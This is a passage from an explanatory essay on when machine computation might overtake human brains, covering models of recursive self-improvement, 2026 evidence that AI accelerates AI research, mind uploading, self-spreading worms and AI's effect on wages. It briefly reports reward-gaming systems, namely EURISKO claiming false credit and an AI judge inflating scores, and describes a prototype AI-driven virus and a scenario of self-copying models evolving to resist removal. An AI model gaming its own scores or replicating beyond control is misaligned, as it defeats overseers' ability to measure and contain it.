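An agent that became slightly more intelligent than everyone who has tried would still have achieved something remarkable, and it could then try something harder. AI developers can check whether a training method reaches the same loss with less computation, or whether a program gives the same results in half the time, without a general test of intelligence. Checking an improvement in these ways takes far less insight than discovering it.

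The argument has more force where no good test exists. EURISKO, a program from 1981, learned to claim false credit in the list of discoverers, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026). In a more recent experiment, an AI that judged other AI judges drifted towards giving high scores. A system that both proposes changes and scores them may learn to raise its scores without getting better at the task. Developers can guard against this by keeping the tests out of the system's reach, but then someone other than the system decides what counts as an improvement.

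### When progress would speed up

If self-improvement is possible, the next problem is whether each improvement makes later ones come faster. Economists have adapted a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. If *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. The model says that *A* improves at the rate

*dA*/*dt* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*),

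where *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is the return to more research at any one time. It is usually below 1, because two teams working at once duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the hardware stays fixed. The amount of research labour is then the computing power, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

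(*dA*/*dt*) / *A* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

Everything on the right except *A* is constant, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ* − *β*). If *λ* exceeds *β*, the growth rate rises as software improves. If *β* is larger, it falls, even though AI is doing all the work and the amount of AI labor increases every month. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

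| | *λ* − *β* = 0.3 | *λ* − *β* = 0 | *λ* − *β* = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Third doubling | 7.9 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

The doubling times in the first column add up to about 64 months, even with infinitely many doublings, so efficiency would become infinite after a little more than five years. Yudkowsky's example of the speed explosion uses the same kind of series. In reality, something would stop the process before then.

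Researchers usually express the condition as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, called the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and progress accelerates if *r* exceeds 1. With *λ* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.6, for instance, *r* is 1.5. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + *λ* − *β*, which exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases.

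Small changes in *λ* or *β* can therefore determine whether progress accelerates or slows. Researchers can't observe either directly, so they estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both double every year, *r* is 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measured effort by the number of human researchers in the field. In image recognition, one of their examples, the computing power needed to run a program that performs at a given level fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1.

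Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1. They count both researchers and the computing power used for experiments as research effort, and estimate that each has grown about threefold a year. They also take software to have become about three times as efficient each year. Other estimates of software progress that they list range from 1.5-fold a year at small scale to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a model. If effort grows threefold a year, those extremes would make *r* about 0.4 and 2.1. The data are therefore compatible with progress either speeding up or slowing down under full automation.

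Even a value of *r* well above 1 might not produce the vertical curve that the simplest equations imply. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that each round of improvement takes time. If developers need at least a month to train and test each generation of AI, there can be no more than 12 generations a year, and AI's capability will still be finite at the end of the year, however large the improvements are. Even in theory, capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be faster than any exponential without that.

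### Whether computing power would hold progress back

In the simple model, doubling the number of automated researchers always increases research output. Critics object that researchers need chips to test their ideas. On fixed hardware, a million automated researchers would have to share the chips that a few thousand people now use for experiments, and most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. Experiments already take most of the computing power companies devote to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and about 10% on final training runs.

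Eth and Davidson accept that scarce chips and long training runs would slow progress, but think that an explosion might happen anyway. Better algorithms have reduced the computation that experiments need in the past. If a test needs half as many operations, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Better algorithms can also shorten training runs, so both obstacles may weaken as software improves. Two economists tried to use changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips to measure how far extra researchers can make up for missing chips, but their results were inconclusive.

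In a 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress in algorithms helps mainly when training runs are very large. Researchers with a fixed number of chips might therefore invent excellent algorithms but have no run big enough to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to develop methods that suit small runs. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they would have good reason to develop them.

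Some kinds of software also have little room left to improve. If the code that controls a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's theoretical maximum speed, no researcher can do more than double that speed. AI is probably best at improvements that are quick to check, and many of these have similar limits. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows once AI has used up the improvements it is good at making.

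METR saw something similar when it tested how far agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. People who had contributed to the competition estimated that each 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars of computation per run they found hardly any more, while further spending on human labour continued to produce gains. The test covers only one optimisation task, so it is weak evidence about research as a whole.

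### How much AI speeded up AI research in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests of what a model can do cannot show how much the model speeds up the development of the next one. That evidence has to come from inside the AI companies, which have a stake in what it shows.

Cunningham and colleagues used some of it to estimate how strong the feedback is. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With *r* at about 1, software doubles in efficiency each time research effort doubles. The loop can therefore sustain itself if each 4.5-point rise at least doubles research effort, because that doubling raises the score by another 4.5 points. This requires effort to grow by at least about 15% per point.

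To see whether this was happening, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain is two doublings over 16 points, or about 9% per point, so the feedback was too weak to sustain itself. The paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still, but also that the effect of each point is increasing.

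The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

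METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, as CNA reports in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If that estimate is right, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year, but it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training a model.

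The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the figure of 1.9. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other laboratories. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the acceleration shows up mainly in models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in the spring and no lasting change of pace.

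Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Salvaggio points out that the study appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market flotation. METR has not always endorsed the company's account of itself, though. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

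Anthropic had described its progress more cautiously in August, telling the public that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of that report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that it had already passed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The August statement and the November study therefore disagree less about the facts than their wording suggests.

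Employees report gains much larger than the change in pace. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model scores less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, a true doubling of research effort would meet the threshold Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

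However, people who are 12 times as productive ought to produce more than a twofold acceleration. They probably overestimate the help they get, and the slow parts of research are probably ones that AI speeds up less. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, since Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Under Amdahl's law, a project that spends half its time on steps AI cannot speed up can never run more than twice as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

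Counts of code are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this means each researcher's output more than doubled, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. He noted that others at METR disagree.

Anthropic also compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

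OpenAI measures how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that between March and October the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its researchers hand over. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

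People still supplied most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with every central idea in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce work that needs close checking before anyone uses it on a larger scale.

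Language models may be weak at execution as well as taste. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra found problems with both in four attempts at autonomous research by language models, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate.

None of these measures shows that an improved AI is better at making the next improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on what OpenAI calls its RSI Index, and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. Huxiu explains that the index measures how well a model can take part in AI research, and that OpenAI has not published all the tasks or their weights. A score of 100% would not mean that recursive self-improvement had occurred.

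Small experiments come closer to recursive self-improvement. A research agent called AIDE² ran for eight days without supervision and found seven successive improvements to its own program, some of which helped on tasks it had not seen. Huxiu notes that nobody has shown that the final version was better at improving programs than the first. AIDE² also left its underlying language model unchanged.

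In November, a team from six American universities let a model edit its own parameters. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Each session started from the original model, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. Wen's September survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. It found no study that established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

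If any feedback counts as recursive self-improvement, then it is happening. There is some evidence of acceleration at one company, but no evidence yet that the acceleration could sustain itself without more people and chips.

### What the crossing needs

Even if AI research accelerated sharply, machines would not necessarily overtake brains any sooner. Better software does not add to machines' total computation, and companies that had it might buy fewer chips, although demand has so far grown faster than efficiency.

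Total computation grows when people make more or better chips, which requires continued investment. If spending stayed at its 2026 level and chips kept improving at their historical rate, the crossing would come at about the end of 2039 on the middle estimate, even if AI did no research. Under the same assumptions, if spending fell to half its 2026 level and stayed there, the date would move to about 2042.

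Both cases require better chips. Without them, the 2026 level of spending would add about 32 million H100-equivalents a year, and it would take more than 120 years to reach the 4.1 billion that the middle estimate requires. Chips wear out much sooner than that, so the total would level off far below the human total. Machines would overtake people only on the lowest estimates of how much computation a brain does.

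Better chips depend on design software that is decades older than today's AI systems, and people directed its use throughout. Mahoney once thought that relying on this software might count as self-improvement. The crossing does not need AI that improves AI, let alone self-sustaining acceleration, so the fourth premise holds on those narrower definitions.

Feedback could still bring the date forward. Huxiu reports that, according to OpenAI, AI has improved some chip designs by up to about 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. If the whole gain went into computing speed, it would be about a fifth of a doubling, or less than two months of growth at the recent pace. Even if AI found several such improvements every year, manufacturers would still have to make the chips, and new factories take years to build.

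The effect would be much larger if AI also automated some of that physical work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, better software, better hardware and higher output reinforce one another, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The model is deliberately simple and must fail at some point, since real growth can't be infinite, but it suggests that modest automation outside software could matter a great deal.

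Revenue is already contributing to AI progress, because better models earn more money, which buys more chips to train better models. This loop would work even if people did all the research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Yampolskiy reports a similar argument by a researcher named Hall, who argued that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware than to redesign itself, because it could not compete with a company such as Intel.

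If revenue were high enough for the stock of chips to double every seven months again, instead of every 8.7, the middle estimate of the crossing would move from mid-2031 to mid-2030. If revenue disappointed investors and spending stopped growing, the crossing would come five to eight years later. The date therefore depends more on whether AI earns enough to pay for the next round of chips than on anything AI has so far contributed to chip design.

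## Mind uploading and self-replicating programs

Mind uploading and self-replicating programs, the other two events in the fourth premise, also depend on manufactured chips. An uploaded mind is a program, so it can run only on computers that people have already built. A self-replicating program such as a worm spreads across computers that belong to others. Neither directly adds to total machine computation, though either could change how much hardware people want to buy.

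### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Mind uploading requires an emulation of the brain rather than a simulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain that a simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation produces them by the same internal processes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

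The first step in uploading a mind is to scan the brain. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2–2.8 × 10²¹ bytes), or about 1% of all the data the world generated in 2025.

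Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original *C. elegans* project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping one person's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would lower the cost for a human brain to roughly $100 billion.

The second step is to turn the map into a working model. A wiring diagram does not show how strongly each synapse acts or how readily each neuron fires, so researchers also need recordings from living brains. The most complete simultaneous recordings of any animal's neurons covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of *C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a whole mammalian brain will remain extremely difficult. Researchers would therefore have to infer from structure what most human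 neurons do, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

Running the model is a smaller problem, though still a large one. The report estimates that simulating each mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At the same rates, a human brain would need 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and up to 2.6 petabytes. The computation is at least 26 times Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is for a program that need not copy the brain's mechanisms. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that even with the simplest model neurons, one human brain would take 20,000 GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100. They would spend most of their time moving data.

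### Progress by 2026

The largest complete brain maps are of fruit flies. In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that within days a developer had connected a simulation of this network to the shooter DOOM. Images from the game stimulated the fly's visual neurons, and the resulting activity moved the player and fired the gun. The developer had chosen which cells operated which controls, so the simulated fly had not learned to play.

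In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues ran a more careful test, modelling over 127,400 neurons from an earlier map of a female fly's brain. They adjusted only one number, which scaled the strength of every synapse. The model's predictions agreed with experiments in 91% of 164 cases, mostly about feeding and grooming. However, most of the virtual brain was inactive, and the model could not fly, learn or sing.

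The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped in such detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. By 2025 they had fully checked 104 of the piece's roughly 16,000 neurons.

Researchers have also run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, but none of them copies a particular person's brain. A 2024 model from Fudan University took two minutes on about 14,000 GPUs to simulate each second of activity. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. They used brain scans to estimate how densely regions connect, then drew the individual synapses at random. Because those synapses never change, the program can regenerate them from a random seed instead of storing them. An upload could not use this shortcut, since a person's synapses hold what that person has learned.

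An upload would also need a model fitted to one particular brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, describes large simulations of this kind as poorly suited to such fitting because running them repeatedly takes so much computation.

Schons thinks a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades. On the middle estimate, machine computation exceeds that of human brains in 2031, or in about 2039 if spending on chips stops growing, so this will probably happen before the first upload. Mass uploading would take longer still. At 20,000 GPUs each, a billion uploads would need a million times as many chips as existed at the end of 2025. At the recent rate of growth, the world would not have that many until about 2040.

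### Whether an upload counts as human

Suppose that uploading nevertheless becomes cheap, and that an upload needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as a brain. The world's 8.2 billion brains together perform 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Machines have reached 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s and, at the recent pace of growth, would overtake brains in about nine days. Suppose a billion people then upload overnight by a method that destroys their brains.

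The remaining biological brains perform 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. If uploads count as machines, the crossing happened during the night, without any new hardware. If uploads count as people, the human total is still 8.2 × 10²⁴, and the uploads occupy 10²⁴ of the machines' capacity, leaving 7 × 10²⁴ for the machine side. The crossing then happens when the hardware reaches 9.2 × 10²⁴, nearly two months later.

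If a fraction *u* of humanity uploads and the human total was *H*, the hardware must reach *H*(1 − *u*) under the first rule and *H*(1 + *u*) under the second. The table gives both thresholds in units of 10²⁴ FLOP/s and the time between them if hardware doubles every 8.7 months.

| People who upload | Uploads count as machines | Uploads count as people | Difference in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 8.2 | None |
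| One billion | 7.2 | 9.2 | 3 months |
| Half of humanity | 4.1 | 12.3 | 14 months |
| Nine in ten | 0.8 | 15.6 | 3 years |

Uploads could also run faster than brains, and their owners could copy them. If every copy counts as a person, all the chips that run copies move to the human side. Let *M* be the total capacity of the hardware, *s* the share of it that runs uploads, and *B* the total for the remaining biological brains. Machines are ahead only if

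*M*(1 − *s*) > *B* + *M* × *s*.

If *s* is a half or more, this can never be true, however many chips people make. The second premise is that the human total barely grows, but once people can live on chips, that total could grow as fast as the supply of chips. If machines overtook people, people could regain the lead by giving more of the hardware to uploads.

The point at which machine knowledge exceeds human knowledge also depends on whether uploads count as machines or humans. On Landauer's estimate, a billion uploads would hold about 10¹⁸ bits of learned knowledge, nearly 300,000 times as much as a trillion-parameter model can hold. This would include the tacit skills and local facts that are hardest for machines to acquire.

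### Whether the person survives

One reason to count an upload as human is that it might be the same person as before. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) argues that this is plausible if the change is gradual. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that responds to the rest of the brain just as the old tissue did. After 100 months, no biological brain is left. Throughout the process, Dave behaves normally and keeps saying that he is conscious.

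Chalmers thinks Dave would be right about that. If consciousness vanished when surgeons replaced one part, they could replace that part in smaller pieces, until a single neuron made the difference between full consciousness and none, which is hard to believe. If consciousness faded slowly instead, Dave might lose all experience of sound while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it more plausible that consciousness stays. He then argues that replacing 1% of a brain does not turn its owner into someone else. So Dave after one month is still Dave, Dave after two months is the same person as Dave after one, and so on up to the hundredth month.

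The main objection is that many small changes can add up to a large one, just as removing one grain at a time eventually eliminates a heap of sand. Dave might survive each month almost completely and yet hardly survive all 100. Chalmers replies that the matter in ordinary brains also changes over the years, and few people believe this is slowly killing them. His reply is less convincing to someone who thinks a person has to be a living organism, because ordinary turnover replaces living tissue with living tissue.

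Scanning methods, by contrast, slice up a dead brain, and the emulation would be a copy. Chalmers also sets out the case against survival by copying. If a harmless scan left the original Dave alive, most people would say that he was still Dave and that the digital copy was not. It would be strange if killing the original made the copy Dave.

Against this, Chalmers imagines speeding up the gradual replacement from months to hours and then to seconds. It is hard to say at what speed Dave would stop surviving, so perhaps he would survive an instant replacement too. An opponent can answer that the person survives because of the intermediate stages, which an instant replacement lacks. Chalmers leans towards thinking the person would survive, but he would hesitate before having his own brain destroyed. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact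 duplicate from new matter. Of the 931 who took part, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% death.

On another view, a person continues as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. A billion uploads would then count as the original people if the scans had destroyed their brains, but not if the originals had survived. The same programs on the same chips would therefore be counted differently depending on what had happened to the original bodies.

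### Programs that copy themselves

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first worms to spread widely over the Internet. The usual estimate, little more than a guess, is that it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected. It infected many of them repeatedly, until the copies took up so much processing time that the machines became almost unusable. The copies added no computers to the Internet, and for a few days the existing ones did less useful work.

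A worm spreads to existing computers without building new ones, so it doesn't add to the total computing capacity of machines. If we counted only the computation that machines actually perform, a worm running on idle computers would raise the total, but only up to the capacity of the existing chips. A worm could also reduce total capacity indirectly if owners responded by switching machines off or buying fewer.

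A worm can change who controls existing computing power, because it can bring computers that belong to many owners under one program's control. On the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, just over 1% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would provide enough computing power for a superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it. A worm that controlled those chips would still need the software, and it would have to coordinate machines that exchange data over the Internet far more slowly than chips in the same building do.

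Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, reports that researchers have built a prototype virus that uses AI models to spread.

### Evolution among the copies

This account of worms assumes that the copies stay as their author wrote them. If they differ, and some spread faster than others, the faster ones become more common without anyone choosing them. Suppose one copy in a million has a change that makes its numbers grow 10% faster per day than the others'. Its descendants will equal all the others in number after about 145 days, because 1.1¹⁴⁵ is roughly a million. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection favours the copies that best escape attempts to destroy them, so each clean-up leaves behind those that are hardest to remove.

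*The Next Ecology*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which AI models copy and improve themselves. Without customers to serve, they could adapt to whatever hardware they controlled and might develop abilities that no leading laboratory had seen. Evolution rather than design could then become the main source of improvement. Mahoney excluded genetic algorithms when he asked for a model of recursive self-improvement, so this process would not qualify by his standard.

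Evolution may not take programs very far. Random changes usually break a program, so useful variation would have to come from models that can edit themselves well. The smaller models in the November experiment on self-editing could not do this, and small models are the ones that would fit on most computers. Selection also favors spreading, which need not take much intelligence, since bacteria have been very good at it for billions of years.

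Even very capable evolved programs could not copy a chip, so they could increase total machine computation only by getting someone to make more hardware, for instance by earning money to rent computers. Wheat spread across the world in a similar way, because farmers found it worth planting.

The weaker form of the fourth premise therefore holds for both events, since machines can overtake brains without uploads or worms. The stronger form, that neither would affect the date, is false for uploading, because counting uploads differently can move the crossing by years or even reverse it. A worm would probably have little effect on the date, but if one controlled much of the world's hardware, the machine total would no longer reflect how much computing power the hardware's owners could use.

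## What the crossing would mean for work and wages

Machines overtook people in physical power long ago. Smil (2004), in *World History and Energy*, estimates that a healthy adult can sustain only 50 to 90 watts of useful work. If all 8.2 billion people worked day and night at 75 watts, they would deliver about 0.6 terawatts, less than a fifth of the world's average electricity generation. Yet most adults still have jobs, though working horses have almost disappeared from rich countries.

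### Why engines replaced horses and not people

Horses did well for most of the Industrial Revolution. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, report that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways put stagecoaches out of business. Then cars and tractors arrived. According to *Book: Energy and Civilization* (2018), a blog review of one of Smil's histories, internal combustion engines surpassed America's working animals in total power around 1910, and the number of horses peaked in 1917. By 1960 only about three million were left.

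The economist Wassily Leontief (1979) used horses to show what is odd about measuring productivity as output per worker. If tractors replace nine horses in ten and the harvest stays the same, the harvest per horse rises tenfold while farmers want fewer and fewer horses. In 1983 he predicted that demand for human labour would fall as demand for horses had.

People escaped this fate because someone had to operate the engines. In 1900 a Great Plains farmer ploughing with six large horses controlled at most 5 kilowatts (Smil, 2017, *Fossil-Fueled Civilization*). A century later his great-grandson controlled more than 250 kilowatts from the cab of a tractor. The tractor made an hour of the farmer's attention far more productive and replaced the horses. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that labour was the scarce input in the industrial age, and estimates that average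 returns to labour rose to about 20 times what people need to subsist.

People who lost jobs to engines could also learn other jobs, whereas horses, as the magazine Commonweal points out, can only pull and carry. But most of those other jobs needed judgement, speech or skilled hands, which engines lacked. A machine that could think as well as a person could drive the tractor and do most of the jobs the driver might retrain for. The precedent is reassuring only while people can do some useful work better or more cheaply than machines.

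*You are not a horse*, an essay that rejects Leontief's comparison, points out that demand for human labour would fall to zero only if none of the money people spent went to a human worker anywhere in the supply chain, including whoever cleaned the factory. That is very unlikely, but wages could become too low to live on well before demand reached zero. Demand for horses had not reached zero by 1960 either, when America still had three million of them.

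### Work when computers can do every job

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models what would happen to pay if computers could do all human work. His two main assumptions are that some finite amount of computation will eventually be able to replace a human worker in each kind of work, and that the supply of computation grows without limit. The first assumption covers physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and work such as therapy, where he supposes that enough computation could make up for the missing human touch. He also assumes competitive markets, in which workers and chips earn what they add to output.

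Computation cannot grow without limit, but Restrepo's results require only that it becomes very large compared with the work people do. The other assumption, that computers can replace everyone, is more doubtful because it concerns software that does not yet exist.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow indefinitely unless the amount of that work also grows, or if the value of an extra unit of it rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, and its price will not soar. This might include crafts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and academic economics.

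If some kind of bottleneck work were left to people alone, the economy would soon have too little of it, because the number of people barely grows. Its price would rise until it was worth using chips to do it. Computers therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them. Some supplementary work is still done only by people, because the chips are worth more elsewhere.

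Once computers can do a job, no employer will pay a person more than the computation would cost. If replacing a worker takes *α* units of computation, and each unit earns *A*, the wage is

*α* × *A*.

People earn the most in whichever of their possible jobs would take the most computation to automate. Wages for the supplementary work that computers leave to people are lower than this formula gives, because otherwise employers would automate that work too.

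Suppose that an H100 rents for $3 an hour and that replacing a worker takes as much computation as a brain performs. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, half an H100 is enough, so the worker can earn at most $1.50 an hour. The limit is $150 an hour at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 1.5 cents an hour at 10¹³. Uncertainty about the brain's computing power therefore makes the limit uncertain by a factor of 10,000. H100 rents after human-level AI may also differ greatly from today's.

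Now let *H* be the computation needed to replace all workers, and let *Q* be the computation that machines perform. Each unit earns at most the same price whether a person or a chip supplies it, so labour's share of total income cannot exceed

*H* / (*H* + *Q*).

The limit is one half when *Q* equals *H*, 10% when *Q* is nine times *H*, and 1% when *Q* is 99 times *H*. Going from one half to 1% takes about 6.6 doublings of machine computation, or 13 years if the total doubles every two years. As *Q* grows, labour's share approaches zero.

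This gives the computation crossing an economic meaning. If replacing people takes as much computation as their brains perform, labour's share can be no more than about half by the time of the crossing. But *H* depends on software. A program that did a worker's job with a tenth of the computation would lower *H* tenfold, and the share would reach one half more than three doublings earlier. The formula does not apply until software can do all the work, however large *Q* becomes.

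### Why wages can rise while labour's share falls

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and workers receive 60% of it, or $60 billion. If the workers' share falls to 12% but output grows to $1,000 billion, they receive $120 billion, twice as much as before.

Restrepo concludes that total wages would be higher after human-level AI than before it. Suppose that an hour on a chip costs $3 and can either write 100 contracts or answer 1,000 phone calls. A contract then costs 3 cents and a call 0.3 cents. Someone who can write one contract or answer 20 calls in an hour can earn 6 cents by answering calls. That wage is tiny, but it buys two contracts, twice as many as the person could have written in that hour without AI.

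His general argument is that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If they were worth more there than in the rest of the economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so workers as a group must earn at least as much as they would in the zone.

People in the zone would need food as well as contracts and phone calls, however. Growing food takes land and energy, and they would have to outbid the owners of data centres for both. If food did not get much cheaper, someone who earned 6 cents an hour would starve. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the economy needs scarce resources other than computation and human skill. He replies that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that total income from wages and such resources would still rise, though a higher total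 may do little for people who own none of these resources.

In the basic model, wages settle at a fixed level while output keeps growing. If AI also does scientific research, new technology makes both people and chips more productive, so the equations imply that wages keep rising even as labour's share of income falls towards zero.

These results are about workers as a group. How an individual fares depends partly on whether chips or software hold automation back. If chips are scarce, firms automate each task only once it becomes worthwhile, and people move gradually to other tasks. If chips are plentiful and software is the obstacle, firms automate a task as soon as a program can do it. Someone whose last remaining task is automated this way suddenly loses the extra pay that scarcity brought.

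### Work that might stay scarce

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Even if machines are better at everything, people should do the work in which their disadvantage is smallest. In the example above, a chip gives up ten calls for every contract it writes and a person gives up 20, so people should answer calls.

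Restrepo accepts this but denies that it protects wages. A trading partner that is far larger than the other makes both goods and sets their prices. Chips would write the contracts and also answer most of the calls, so a person could charge no more than 0.3 cents for a call. Comparative advantage determines which job a person should take, but it does not guarantee that the job will pay for their food. Horses presumably had a comparative advantage over tractors in some tasks, but farmers still stopped keeping them.

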